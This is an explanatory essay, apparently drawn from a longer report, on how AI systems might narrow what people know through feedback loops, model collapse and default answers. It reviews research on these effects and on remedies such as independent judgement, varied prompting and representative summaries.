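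Independence also helps little when people know nothing about the question. If 101 residents each tossed a coin to choose between two plans, their votes would be independent and the majority would be right half the time. If each had only a 40% chance of choosing the better plan, perhaps because of a popular myth about the river, the majority would be right about 2% of the time. Those residents would do much better if they all relied on the same good source, even one that was sometimes wrong.

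It also matters whether residents share the evidence or only the conclusion. Ten people who have the survey's measurements can check them against what they know, and if one of them remembers that the river changed course after the survey, she can say so. If all ten have read only that dredging won't work, she may never realise that her memory is relevant.

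## How narrowing could build up over time

Suppose the flooded town asks an AI system for advice, and the answer barely mentions storing water upstream. The council's report, the local newspaper and a few blogs repeat the answer, and search engines add those pages to their indexes. A year later, another town asks a similar question. The system finds several pages that trace back to the first answer, and its new answer says even less about upstream storage. AI companies also collect these pages to train their next models.

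Whether the narrowing grows depends on how much knowledge is lost in each round and how much new knowledge comes in. If each round halved the number of pages that mention storage, four rounds would leave about 6% of them. But if engineers also published a few new studies of storage every year, the pages would never run out. Nobody has observed the whole loop, so most of the research uses mathematical models and simulations, whose results depend heavily on their assumptions.

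### Cheap answers and rare knowledge

In *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, Peterson (2024) argues that AI makes typical knowledge easier to get, while rare knowledge takes as much effort as before, so people shift towards what is typical. Peterson calls the result *knowledge collapse*, a progressive narrowing of the information people can readily reach. According to The Decoder, the term also covers people placing less value on looking for diverse knowledge. AI answers can narrow what people see even when they are true. For example, if somebody asks what causes inflation and a chatbot replies "monetary policy", it has left out economists' other explanations.

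*How AI Might Be Recycling—and Shrinking—Knowledge*, an online version of part of the paper, describes the model. People decide whether to look for new knowledge based on what they personally gain, but whatever they find becomes public. They can pay full price to draw on the whole range of knowledge, or use a cheaper AI-assisted method that covers only the middle of the range. Public knowledge consists of the 100 most recent contributions, and society is worse off the further these are from the full range.

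Because old contributions drop out, rare knowledge survives only if people keep adding it. Suppose one contribution in 50 is about upstream storage. There is about a 13% chance that none of the latest 100 mention it. If four-fifths of contributions start coming from an AI system that never mentions storage, that chance rises to about 67%. In the default version of Peterson's model, public beliefs ended up 2.3 times further from the truth with a 20% discount on AI-generated content than with no discount.

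Collapse isn't automatic in Peterson's model, because people can still seek out rare knowledge and will if they expect it to be worth it. Collapse also depends on AI making only typical knowledge easier to get. A research agent that finds an obscure engineering report makes rare knowledge easier to get too, and in Wright and colleagues' tests, models made a wider variety of claims when they could draw on search results.

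Peter and colleagues add that AI answers are becoming easier to access than alternatives such as libraries, and that a few companies control the systems that supply those answers.

### Why people settle for the default

*Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (Castro, Gao and Martin, 2023) shows that variety can fall even if the AI system is excellent and its users know exactly what they want, because explaining what they want takes effort.

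Take residents who want to write to the council. Each has a preferred length for the letter, and the preferences follow a bell curve with an average of 400 words and a standard deviation of 100. The AI system knows the curve but not what any particular resident wants. A resident can accept the default letter of 400 words, explain what she wants and get something closer to it, or write the letter herself. She chooses whichever costs her least. If she uses the system, her cost is:

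(gap between the letter she wants and the one she gets)² + λ × information she provides

λ is the cost of explaining. Writing the letter herself leaves no gap but has a fixed cost. With the costs that Castro and colleagues use for their main illustration, their formulas give these results:

| Length she wants | What she does | Average length she gets |
|---|---|---|
| 480 words | Accepts the default | 400 |
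| 500 words | Explains a little | 450 |
| 600 words | Explains more | 557 |
| 850 words | Writes it herself | 850 |

About 61% of residents accept the default, a standard letter. Those who end up furthest from what they wanted are the ones who find that letter only just good enough to accept, like the resident who wanted 480 words. Residents with more unusual preferences end up closer because they explain what they want or do the work themselves.

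The arithmetic is easiest to follow if everyone explains equally well. Call the variance of people's preferences 1, and suppose that after reading a resident's message, the system is still uncertain about what she wants, with a variance of 0.4. Its best guess lies between her message and the average, with a weight of 0.6 on the message and 0.4 on the average. The letters then vary less than the preferences do:

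variance of letters = variance of preferences − remaining uncertainty = 1 − 0.4 = 0.6

When the system isn't sure what somebody wants, its safest guess is a letter near the average, so its letters lose variety. The exact subtraction works only if all messages are equally precise, but in the full model people choose how much to explain. Castro and colleagues prove that variance still falls there if everyone uses the system, and that it falls further as explaining gets harder.

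Any leaning in the default also spreads to the letters residents send the council. If the standard letter slightly favours the wall, so does the letter of everyone who accepts it. Few people would complain, because a small shift brings the default closer to what nearly half of them wanted and moves it away from the rest by about the same amount. In the model, the leaning in people's letters is never larger than the leaning in the system, and it shrinks as explaining gets easier.

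### What happens over many rounds

Castro and colleagues then let each new system learn from the letters that people produced with the previous one. Residents' preferences stay the same, but the system now expects them to be more alike than they are, so it gives less weight to what each resident asks for. If everyone keeps explaining exactly as well as in the example above, variety falls like this:

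| Round | Weight on the resident's message | Variance of letters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.10 |

In the full model, residents can respond by explaining more. Whether that keeps the letters varied depends on how unusual the most unusual people are. If preferences have a limit, say because nobody wants a letter of more than 1,000 words, the most that anyone can gain by explaining is limited too. But residents have to explain more and more to get a letter that differs from the default. After a finite number of rounds, explaining isn't worth it for anybody, and every letter is the same.

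If preferences have no limit, someone's will always be far enough from the default to make explaining them worth the effort. Outputs then never become identical in a finite number of rounds, although their variance may still shrink towards zero. Castro and colleagues believe the variance does shrink to zero when preferences follow a bell curve, but they haven't proved it. Variety survives under a distribution in which extreme preferences are much more common. In their simulations, outputs gathered around a few alternatives as well as the default, so a population could look divided into camps even as it narrowed.

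These results assume that everybody has to use the system. If people can also do the work themselves with a fixed amount of effort, variance never falls below some positive level. As the letters become more alike, the system works less well for people with unusual requests, until they find it easier to write their own. Their letters become part of the next system's training data, which makes that system better at unusual requests. People then come back to it, and the narrowing starts again. In simulations, variety rose and fell without disappearing.

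The protection works only if some people would rather do the job themselves than accept the fully uniform version, and still can. Castro and colleagues warn that it weakens if the most unusual users lose their skills. These users' work is also the most valuable for training. In one simulation, the researchers replaced 1% of each round's training data with work from the people with the most extreme preferences, and the variance settled at 0.57. When they instead used 50 times as much work from the half of the population closest to the average, the variance settled at 0.05.

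Castro and colleagues deliberately study matters of taste, where every output is good enough and no preference is wrong. But some flood plans are better than others, and the model doesn't account for whether a lost plan was good or bad. It also assumes that AI-assisted letters never change what people want.

### When the same belief counts twice

An AI system can also return people's own beliefs to them as if they were new evidence. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of people who each keep measuring the same quantity, such as the height of a river, and all consult one system. The system learns from their beliefs and advises them. They treat its advice as independent, although part of it is their own earlier opinion, so they become more confident. The system then learns from their increased confidence.

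Whether this gets out of hand depends on one number:

number of people × the system's trust in people × people's trust in the system

A trust of 0.1 means counting the other side's stated confidence at a tenth of its face value. With 100 residents and trust levels of 0.1 and 0.05, multiplying the three numbers gives 0.5. Repeated opinions then lose half their force each time round, and fresh measurements eventually lead everyone to the truth. With trust levels of 0.1 and 0.2, the product is 2, so repeated opinions double in force each time round and later measurements hardly count. Qiu and colleagues call this second outcome *lock-in*, a state in which one set of beliefs becomes dominant and very hard to change.

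Qiu and colleagues prove that above the threshold of 1, the group will almost certainly not settle on the exact truth, but they don't show how large the error will be. It could be an inch or ten feet. They also note that people give each person's view less weight as a group grows, so even millions of users may not push the group past the threshold. Fact-checking, and abilities that AI systems develop without learning from people, also work against lock-in.

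Qiu and colleagues then simulated the process in ordinary language. They gave 100 copies of a small model, GPT-4.1 Nano, opinions on four topics from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for young people. Another copy played an expert that knew only what the 100 had told it. Over 200 rounds, opinions on one topic went from two opposing clusters to a single narrow one. This shows that the process can happen when every participant is the same language model and gets no outside information, but people might be much harder to sway.

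The study's evidence about real people comes from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with chatbots. Qiu and colleagues found that the variety of concepts in users' messages dropped suddenly after the release of new GPT versions and stayed lower. They describe this as the first real-world evidence of a loop that reinforces users' beliefs. But a new version can also attract different users or lead people to use it for different tasks, and either could change what they type. In some cases variety rose over time, and the researchers suggest this may be because users found more ways to use the models. The usage data are consistent with a loop, but they are far from showing that people's beliefs narrowed.

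### When systems learn from their own writing

Chance alone can remove rare ideas when a system learns from its own output. If a model mentions upstream storage in 10% of its answers, there is a 35% chance that none of ten articles, each based on a different answer, will mention it. A later model that learned only from those articles could not recover the idea. Researchers call the damage that repeated training on AI output does to models *model collapse*, which is distinct from knowledge collapse, a narrowing of what people can find out.

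Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, measured this loss with a simple program that predicts each word from the two before it. The first version was trained on part of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, and each later version was trained on text generated by the one before, with varying amounts of Darwin's own text mixed in. The table shows how many rare words were still in the training text after 12 generations, compared with the start.

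| Share of Darwin's text in each generation | Rare words remaining |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| 10% | 49% |
| 30% | 75% |
| 50% | 86% |

When Le kept all the earlier training text and added to it, no rare words disappeared. AI companies can keep their old data too, so the first row describes an unlikely extreme. Le also ran the test with a small neural language model that was reset to its original settings at the start of each generation, and it kept 59% of its rare words after ten generations without fresh text.

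Systems that search the web could narrow much faster, because they read a handful of pages for each answer instead of learning from billions. Druck and Smith (2026) simulated this in *RAG Collapse* (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, is another name for retrieval), using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They gave a model the web pages that a commercial AI system had cited for a question and had it answer the question ten times. Then they had it expand an answer into an article, either added the article to the sources or replaced one of the sources with it, and repeated the process.

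For example, GPT-5.2's ten answers about the best streamers on the video site Twitch at first named different people. After five rounds of swapping in one article at a time, all ten named exactly the same streamers. One who had appeared in half the answers was now in all of them, and others who had often appeared were in none. When Druck and Smith reran the simulation, different streamers remained, so luck partly decided which answer became standard.

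Of 1,528 simulations covering 1,019 questions, 79.6% ended with the model giving essentially the same response every time. This collapse did not occur when the researchers added none of the model's own articles to its sources. Even one such article could start it, because models cited their own articles more often than other sources, after accounting for quality.

The simulations don't show how often this happens on the real web. In two of the three versions, the model always received its own articles, while in the third those articles had to compete with the original pages in a search. No version added new pages from other sources, and each article answered exactly the question the model would face again. A real search for flood plans would also turn up new studies, other companies' AI articles and pages by people who disagree. Druck and Smith work for Graphite Growth, a company whose tools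 track AI answers for marketers, so independent researchers should repeat the tests. Still, the models' preference for their own writing means that a small share of AI-written pages could have a large effect.

### Several models instead of one

If the next town's system reads pages written by a different company's model, the two models might correct each other. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* tested a version of this idea by dividing a fixed set of Wikipedia text among one, two, four or 16 copies of a small language model. Each copy learned from its share and wrote new text, which the researchers pooled, shuffled and divided again for the next round.

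A single model did best at first, because it had all the text to learn from. But it got worse with repetition, and over ten rounds a set of four models performed best on average. The longer the process ran, the more models it took to get the best result. Larger models and more data made the single model's decline steeper. Several models still did better when the researchers mixed 10% of the original text into each round.

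However, the experiment measured how well the models predicted real Wikipedia text, not how varied their answers were. Its models were also tiny by current standards, and each first learned from completely separate text. Commercial models learn from much of the same text and often give similar answers, so five companies' models may offer much less protection than five models did in this experiment.

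*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, by Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, also gives a mathematical argument for variety. In its model, AI systems learn from people's beliefs and feed a combined version back to them. Replacing several specialised systems with a single global one makes people's beliefs less accurate on at least one question. If a system updates too quickly, no choice of training weights reliably helps people learn across different conditions.

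### When people stop finding things out

Copying does little harm as long as somebody keeps learning about the river itself. But *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) argues that AI advice might reduce people's reasons to learn for themselves.

In their model, a good decision needs both general knowledge, such as how rivers flood, and knowledge about a particular case, such as whether one resident's cellar will fill. A resident who investigates her own cellar also learns a little about how the river behaves, and some of that reaches her neighbours. She does all the work of investigating but gets only part of the benefit, so even without AI, people investigate less than would be best for the town.

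A homeowner who asks an AI system whether her cellar will flood doesn't have to investigate the question herself. Her decision is at least as good as before, but her neighbours learn nothing from it. If enough people rely on AI in this way, the town's general knowledge shrinks. Investigating then becomes less rewarding, so people do even less of it. MIT Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026) describes the worst case, in which useful general knowledge gradually disappears.

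It follows that moderately accurate AI can help, because people make better decisions and still have a reason to learn. Very accurate AI can make society worse off by removing that reason. A summary by MIT calls the best level of accuracy a "sweet spot". It also describes a tipping point in general knowledge. Above that level, people learn enough to maintain what society knows, but below it, learning and knowledge can decline together.

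Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, criticise both the model and the way people have reported it. Social media posts claimed that it proves AI will destroy human knowledge, but it shows only that this could happen under certain conditions. One is that people cut back sharply on learning when AI gets better. Kallel and El Louadi use a simplified version to show how much depends on this:

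next year's knowledge = this year's knowledge − what the town forgets + what people's efforts add

Suppose the town forgets 10% of what it knows about the river each year, as people retire and the channel shifts, and residents' efforts add 8 points a year. Knowledge settles at 80 points, where yearly losses equal gains. If AI cuts those efforts by a tenth, knowledge settles at 72. If it cuts them by half, knowledge settles at 40, or lower if people who know less also learn less. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar don't estimate how much people would cut back, so we can't tell from their model which outcome is more likely.

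Kallel and El Louadi also object to the assumption that AI can't add to general knowledge. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar themselves mention AI's contribution to protein design as evidence for the view that it complements human learning. People may also use the time they save to investigate something else. A resident who no longer has to worry about her cellar might join a group that measures the river. In the blog post *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins adds that the model has no overlapping generations, so it leaves out older people who pass on what they know, and argues that including them would change its main results.

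The closest real-world evidence comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions in public. Kallel and El Louadi cite a 2024 study by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, which found that questions fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, relative to comparable platforms. Fewer public questions mean fewer public answers for others to learn from. But programmers may have moved the same discussions to private chats and company websites, in which case the knowledge still exists but fewer people can see it.

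Le's paper describes a force that might stop the decline before knowledge disappears. It draws on a 1988 model by the anthropologist Alan Rogers, in which people can either work to find something out or copy someone else without effort. Suppose a correct answer is worth 10 points and the work of finding it takes away 3, so people who do the work gain 7. Copying earns more on average as long as copies are right more than 70% of the time. But as more people copy, fewer check whether the world has changed, and copies become less reliable. At 70%, the two do equally well and copying stops spreading. The group keeps some knowledge, but it ends up no better off than if nobody had ever copied. Le finds that when people can ask an AI model instead of finding out for themselves, the effort of finding out similarly determines how reliable the model ends up.

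### How to tell whether a loop is at work

If a strong feedback loop were already under way, we would expect each generation of models to give less varied answers than the last, with rare ideas disappearing first. Wright and colleagues found more variety in newer models, which is evidence against rapid collapse so far, though other measures give mixed results.

It is weaker evidence against a slow loop, because AI companies can change how they train models, select better data or add search, and any of these could increase variety by more than recycled text reduces it. The measurements also cover what models write, not what people know or write. In the model by Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, people's knowledge could shrink for years while AI answers stayed good. In Castro and colleagues' model, people's letters become more alike even when the system can produce any letter they ask for.

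A future fall in variety wouldn't prove there was a loop either, because a change in training could cause it. To test for a loop, researchers would have to remove the suspected cause. They could ask a search-based system the same few hundred questions twice, first with all the pages it normally finds, then with any pages written by AI or copied from AI answers replaced by equally relevant older ones. If the second set of answers were more varied, recycled writing would be narrowing them. Training two otherwise identical models, one with such pages and one without, would test the slower route through training, but few organisations could afford this at full scale.

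That would still cover only half of the loop, because the recycled answers also have to change what people write. Researchers could record which flood options an AI system tends to leave out, then follow what councils publish over the next few years. It would be good evidence of a loop if those options appeared less often in the reports of councils that relied on the system, but not in those of similar councils that didn't, and if later systems that drew on the councils' reports mentioned the options even less. If the options kept appearing in both groups' reports, people would be bringing in enough from elsewhere to prevent a loop.

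## Ways to gather widely and keep judgement independent

The most obvious remedy for narrowing, and one of the easiest, is for residents to think of their own ideas before they open a chatbot. They can then bring ideas to the town hall that the chatbot didn't list. A council can also change how the AI helps people, searches for information, or summarizes residents' views. Researchers have tested remedies of each kind, mostly on tasks such as inventing products.

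### When to consult AI

Some evidence supports the rule that people should think first and consult AI afterwards. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Too Late to Prune*, cite a 2025 study by Qin and colleagues in which writers converged on a language model's suggestions if they consulted it before having ideas of their own, but not if they consulted it afterwards. But Huang and colleagues' own experiment suggests that people can also wait too long to consult AI.

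The researchers randomly assigned 148 teams of three students in China to five groups. Each team had to combine two everyday objects, such as a backpack and a pet accessory, into new products. Teams spent 15 minutes searching for ideas, 15 minutes choosing and developing the best, and ten minutes checking the result. One group never had AI. Three others could use the same language model, one while searching, one while choosing, and one throughout. The fifth could use it while searching, with a warning under every reply that the reply was only a starting point. Four raters with industry experience scored the proposals without knowing which team wrote them.

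| When the team had AI | Ideas written down before choosing | Proposals submitted | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 3.9 | 2.1 | 4.39 |
| While searching | 19.8 | 2.9 | 4.88 |
| While choosing | 3.8 | 3.6 | 4.52 |
| Throughout | 12.5 | 2.5 | 4.87 |

AI helped teams that had it while they were searching. Teams that first got it while they were choosing asked it about as many questions, but did not do detectably better than teams without it.

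The likely reason is that a larger pool gives a team more to choose from. If the quality of ideas follows a bell curve, the best two of four random ideas average about 0.66 standard deviations above the mean, and the best two of 20 average about 1.64. Huang and colleagues estimate that a gain of this kind would add 0.46 rating points in their experiment, close to the 0.49 they observed. Their estimate assumes that teams recognise the best ideas and that the AI's ideas are as good as the teams' own. Ideas added after a team has chosen don't go through this selection. If a team adds two random ideas to the best two of its four, the average falls from 0.66 to 0.33.

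The teams that started using AI late had thought first, as the rule recommends, but then dropped most of their early ideas. Only 11% of those ideas reappeared in what they submitted, compared with 32% for teams without AI. They went back to searching, and 29% of their questions were requests for new options, compared with 11% during the same 15 minutes for teams that had used AI from the start.

Early access also had a drawback, because those teams wrote down only 1.3 ideas of their own, compared with 3.9 for teams without AI. A council that wants both good plans and independent thinking could give people a few minutes to think alone, then let them use AI, and only then start choosing. This schedule fits both findings, but neither experiment tested it on a group.

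The result is less certain than it looks in the table. The raters agreed only modestly, and the difference between early and late access remains significant after the statistical correction the researchers had planned, but not after the strictest ones. The software also prompted the AI to generate ideas during the search and to refine them during the choice, so the two groups had somewhat different help. The teams expected some credit for the number of proposals, which may have encouraged those with late access to add more.

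A warning is an even easier remedy than a schedule. In the warned teams, the share of submitted sentences that closely matched the AI's text fell from 65% to 47%, with no detectable change in quality. When ten language models scored the same proposals, their scores reflected the benefit of using AI but not the effect of its timing. A council that used AI to grade its flood plans might therefore never learn that it had consulted AI too late.

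Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026), in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, let teams decide for themselves when to use AI. In ten workshops, 54 people listed the benefits and risks of an AI product and ways to reduce the risks. The product was either a chatbot companion or a system for allocating donated kidneys. Teams with AI listed 242 points about the chatbot, and teams without it listed 163. Raters judged the AI-assisted points better on most measures, but no more original. For the kidney system the counts were 138 and 98, with little difference in quality. (The paper puts that second increase at 22%, but its own counts give 41%.)

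Teams mostly turned to AI when they were stuck or running out of time. One participant said nobody in the group wanted to use it "until we'd come up with our own ideas first". Another noticed that people under time pressure became "less critical of what the tool said". Govers and colleagues conclude that AI should at first offer only hints, and only when people need them, and should later help organise ideas.

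The researchers didn't vary the timing, so that advice rests on participants' written comments and on workshop notes and recordings. Each combination of product, brainstorming method and AI access had only one workshop, so a difference between conditions could be a difference between teams. Participants were happiest to let AI sort their ideas into groups, although group headings can change how much attention each idea gets.

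Qadir and Khan (2026), in *From Individual Prompts to Collective Intelligence*, built the same order into lessons for 140 engineering students. Groups wrote and sorted their own questions about internet ethics and worked through the topic together before they consulted AI, first for further perspectives and later for criticism of their analysis. The students valued the combination of group work and AI, but surveys and classroom observation can't show whether it made their judgement more independent.

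### Collecting judgements before discussion

Methods for keeping judgements separate are much older than chatbots. In the 1950s researchers at RAND, an American research institute, developed *Delphi*. Experts answer a questionnaire separately, and a coordinator sends them all an anonymous summary of the answers and reasons. The experts can then revise their answers, and the cycle repeats. In the *nominal group technique*, which Delbecq and Van de Ven described in 1971, people sit together but write down their ideas in silence. They take turns reading the ideas out, clarify them, and then rank them privately.

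These methods stop the first or most senior speaker from setting the direction when a group combines its members' views. In 1958, Taylor, Berry and Block found that four people working alone produced nearly twice as many different ideas between them as four people brainstorming together. In Rowe and Wright's 1999 review of experiments, the Delphi method was more accurate than a simple average of separate judgements in 12 studies, less accurate in two and tied in two. It was more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five comparisons, less accurate in one and tied in two.

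Delphi also tends to produce agreement, which is easy to mistake for accuracy. In an early RAND study, experts estimated how many bombs an attack on American industry would need. Their estimates narrowed from a range of 50 to 5,000 to a range of 167 to 360, but nobody could check whether the final range contained the true number. The method takes several rounds, and the coordinator decides what goes into each summary. If an AI system writes the summaries, its framing reaches every expert.

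A council could use AI in such a process by treating it as one more judge. Suppose the river will rise 10 feet, the two residents guess 6 and 14, and the AI estimates 8. If the council records the residents' guesses before they see the AI's, it can average all three and get about 9.3. If the residents see the AI's estimate first and adopt it, the council gets 8. Treating the AI as only one of three judges can also make the result worse. If the residents had guessed 2 and 8, the average of all three would be 6, which is further from the true figure than the AI's estimate.

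Writing answers down separately also doesn't help if everybody has already asked the same chatbot at home. The council would have to collect people's first answers in the room, or at least ask what they had consulted.

### Questions instead of answers

An AI system can leave more of the thinking to the user by asking questions. *Partnering with Generative AI* (Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel, 2026) tested this with 486 people in the UK, who looked for new uses for car parts such as cameras or sensors. One group had no AI and another had an ordinary chatbot. People in the other three groups first wrote down an idea on their own. The AI then asked one group questions, made suggestions to another, and rewrote the third group's ideas. Experts from a car manufacturer rated the ideas.

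| Type of help | Quality (1 to 5) | Variety across the group | Feeling that the idea is one's own (1 to 7) | Mental effort (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.68 | 0.343 | 6.11 | 57 |
| Questions | 2.96 | 0.379 | 5.71 | 60 |
| Suggestions | 2.78 | 0.333 | 5.24 | 58 |
| Rewriting | 3.11 | 0.309 | 5.03 | 41 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 2.70 | 0.378 | 4.99 | 50 |

AI rewriting gave the best ideas for the least effort, but also the most similar ones. Questions also improved quality, and they left the ideas more varied than people's own first ideas, whereas rewriting left them more similar. Everyone in the rewriting group had come up with an idea before the AI rewrote it, but this didn't prevent their ideas from converging. In a sample of 20 conversations from that group, 90% of people accepted the AI's version without developing it further.

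Maier and colleagues repeated the test by having 640 people invent products for students. Questions again led to better ideas than no help. They also led to more varied ideas than one-step rewriting, though the difference was about half as large as before. Suggestions, which had reduced variety in the first experiment, this time led to far more varied ideas than rewriting did. An ordinary chatbot led to more varied ideas than questions did, but not better ones. The advantage of questions over one-step rewriting looks fairly reliable, while the effect of suggestions seems to depend on the task.

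The "questions" version also supplied facts and an analogy from another field. One participant first proposed using a car's cameras for video calls, then turned the idea into a security system after the AI mentioned that the cameras can see in the dark. That fact may have helped more than any question.

Asking a resident "Who would have to move, and what would they need?" about a flood plan could lead her to think beyond flood walls without giving her an option to copy. But no question will make her think of upstream storage if she has never heard of it. Questions were also about as tiring as having no help in this experiment, and someone with five minutes before a meeting will probably ask for the answer instead.

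### Prompts that raise variety

Users can also ask for more varied answers. Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, collected sets of 100 ideas for products that students could buy for under $50. They used embeddings to measure how much the ideas in each set differed in meaning. Most of the AI ideas came from GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

| Source of the ideas | Variety |
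|---|---|
| Students without AI | 0.773 |
| Models from four companies, pooled | 0.763 |
| GPT-4o with a range of invented personas | 0.757 |
| GPT-4o solving problems that students had identified | 0.739 |
| GPT-4o with a range of design constraints | 0.735 |
| GPT-4o with a plain request for many ideas | 0.679 |
| AI ideas that the model then made "bolder", twice | 0.575 |
| GPT-4o in separate conversations, one idea each | 0.452 |

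Giving the model a persona, such as a nursing student who works night shifts, brought the variety of its product ideas close to human levels. So did giving it a constraint, such as requiring the product to fold flat into an envelope. Telling the model to be bolder reduced variety, because many of the products ended up with added scents.

The bottom row most closely matches what happens when many residents each ask the same chatbot once. A model writing a long list can avoid repeating its earlier suggestions, but a new conversation has no record of them and tends to produce the most typical idea. A resident can therefore widen her own view by asking for thirty options instead of one, but residents would have to ask different things to widen the town's view. One could ask as a farmer and another as a tenant, or each could start from a problem she has noticed herself.

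A pool of four models from several companies did about as well as the students, but hardly better than its best model, which scored 0.756. Choosing a good model may therefore work almost as well as pooling several, although ordinary users have no easy way to know which model gives the most varied answers.

Another method is to generate many more ideas. When Terwiesch and colleagues increased the number of AI ideas from 100 to 1,000, the average distance from a human idea to the nearest AI idea fell from 0.546 to 0.478. The human idea that was hardest to match was still 0.711 from the nearest AI idea, down from 0.762. Generating a thousand ideas costs almost nothing, but somebody has to read them.

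Zhang and colleagues, who traced some of the loss of variety to raters' preference for familiar text, suggest a simpler prompt in which the user asks for several answers and the probability of each. The model then approximates the range of possible answers instead of giving the most typical one. In creative writing, this increased variety by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1.

More varied ideas aren't necessarily better. In Terwiesch and colleagues' data, the further a human idea was from anything the AI suggested, the less people wanted to buy the product. The models they tested date from 2023 to early 2025, so newer ones may need less prompting or respond to it differently.

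### Searching from several viewpoints

Asking a system for variety doesn't necessarily change what it reads. STORM, which Shao and colleagues at Stanford University described in 2024, assigns viewpoints before the search begins. It derives several perspectives on the new topic from how Wikipedia articles on related topics are organised. For each perspective, one copy of a language model generates questions, and another generates answers from web pages. The system then turns these conversations into an outline and an article.

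In the flooded town, such a system might take a tenant's perspective and search for moving grants, which a query about the height of a wall would not find. Shao and colleagues tested the idea by removing parts of STORM. It collected about 100 different sources per article with assigned perspectives and about 54 without them. Experienced Wikipedia editors also judged its articles broad in coverage more often than those of a simpler system. However, the articles contained biases from their web sources, and each extra perspective means paying for more searches.

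*AgentDisCo* (Jin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) divides the work by job instead of viewpoint. One agent drafts an outline, while a second looks for gaps in it and writes new search queries to fill them. If an outline on floods covered walls and dredging but not residents of the lowest streets, the second agent could send the first back to search for information about those residents. The system matched or beat several commercial research agents on tests of report quality, but a higher quality score doesn't show that its readers consider more options. All of its developers work at Xiaohongshu, the social-media company whose chatbot Xie and Qi tested.

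A system can also introduce different viewpoints after the search, when it explains what it found. *AI-Voyager* (Gaikwad, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for reading and asking questions about AI laws. A user can ask for a neutral analysis or choose one of five "lenses", including those of a civilian, a policymaker and a philosopher. Every lens draws on the same document, so switching lenses changes only how the system interprets it.

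The researchers had 24 people aged 18 to 24 study two bills, one with the lenses and one without. Most preferred the lenses and felt they had considered more issues in less time. But one participant said working without them "allowed me as a human to think a little bit more", and another worried that ready-made categories could "restrict thinking". Participants also criticised some lenses as vague, repetitive or too similar to the others. The study relied on what participants said and didn't count the perspectives they considered, so they may have overestimated how much the lenses widened their view.

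Citations did little to make people check what they read. One participant praised them as a way to verify the answers and then said, "I have not checked the sources here." Users who want several viewpoints because they distrust a single answer may trust all of those viewpoints.

### When a simulated viewpoint misleads

A lens called "Tenant" may give the impression that tenants have been consulted. Gaikwad and colleagues describe their lenses as ways of analysing a text and do not claim that the lenses represent anyone, but their notes on the interviews include a category for participants who treated a lens as the likely view of a real group.

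In 2025, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson compared answers from 3,200 people with those of language models playing members of 16 demographic groups. The models often sounded more like outsiders imagining a group than like its members, and their answers varied less than real people's. One likely cause is that models learn from a great deal of text that outsiders have written about a group, often with no indication of who wrote it.

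AI systems simulate people more accurately when they know more than demographic details. In 2024, Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave a language model the transcripts. The model predicted the participants' answers to a standard survey 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later. It was less accurate when it had only their demographic details.

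An invented tenant is therefore most likely to mislead when real tenants disagree, when they have written little about themselves online, or when the question depends on local facts. It might complain about rents when tenants by this river mainly worry about who will pay for the move. The council can still use the invented tenant to find questions it had overlooked, and then ask the people who live there.

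### A guarantee for real groups

*Generative social choice*, which Fish and colleagues introduced in 2023, is a method for summarising the views that real people write down. It guarantees that any large enough group is represented in the summary.

Suppose 100 residents write about the floods, and the council wants five statements that represent them. The method assigns 20 residents to each statement. Any 20 residents who share a view should get a statement that represents it. Formally, there must be no possible statement that all 20 would rate at or above some level while each of them rates their assigned statement below that level. This guarantees that, for any alternative statement, at least one of the 20 rates their assigned statement at least as high as the lowest rating the group would give the alternative.

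A language model reads what people wrote, drafts possible statements, and predicts how each resident would rate them. The method ranks the statements by their 20th-highest predicted rating and picks the top one. It assigns the 20 residents with the highest predicted ratings to that statement, then repeats the process with the remaining residents.

Suppose that, of 100 residents, 45 want a wall, 25 want the council to buy the lowest houses, 20 want upstream storage and ten want dredging. Five statements chosen purely for popularity could all be about the wall. With Fish and colleagues' method, two statements represent 40 of the wall's supporters, one represents 20 of those who want the houses bought, and one represents the supporters of storage. The last statement has to be the best compromise between the remaining 20 residents, of whom five want the wall, five want the houses bought and ten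 want dredging.

The supporters of dredging get no statement of their own because there are only ten of them. If the council asked for ten statements, the required group size would fall to ten and they would qualify. But a single resident who knows that the river has changed course would still not qualify, because the guarantee depends on a group's size, not on whether it is right.

The guarantee is exact only if the language model finds the best statement each time and predicts the ratings correctly, though Fish and colleagues prove a weaker version that allows for some error. In a test on how far chatbots should adapt to their users, 93 of 100 participants felt mostly or perfectly represented by their statement. The main drawback is that the council has to survey people first. It should survey them before they ask a chatbot, because if their views have already narrowed, even a perfectly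 representative summary will be just as narrow.

### What developers promise

Most people will accept a chatbot's default behaviour, so the developers' rules matter more than any technique a user has to learn. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution describing how its model, Claude, should behave. It includes "offering balanced perspectives where relevant" and "fostering independent thinking over reliance on Claude". It also warns that a model which talks to so many people could contribute to "a homogenization of views".

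OpenAI's equivalent for ChatGPT, the Model Spec, says the assistant should not pursue an agenda of its own, including through "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints". It also tells the assistant to give more detail on views with more support and to avoid false balance.

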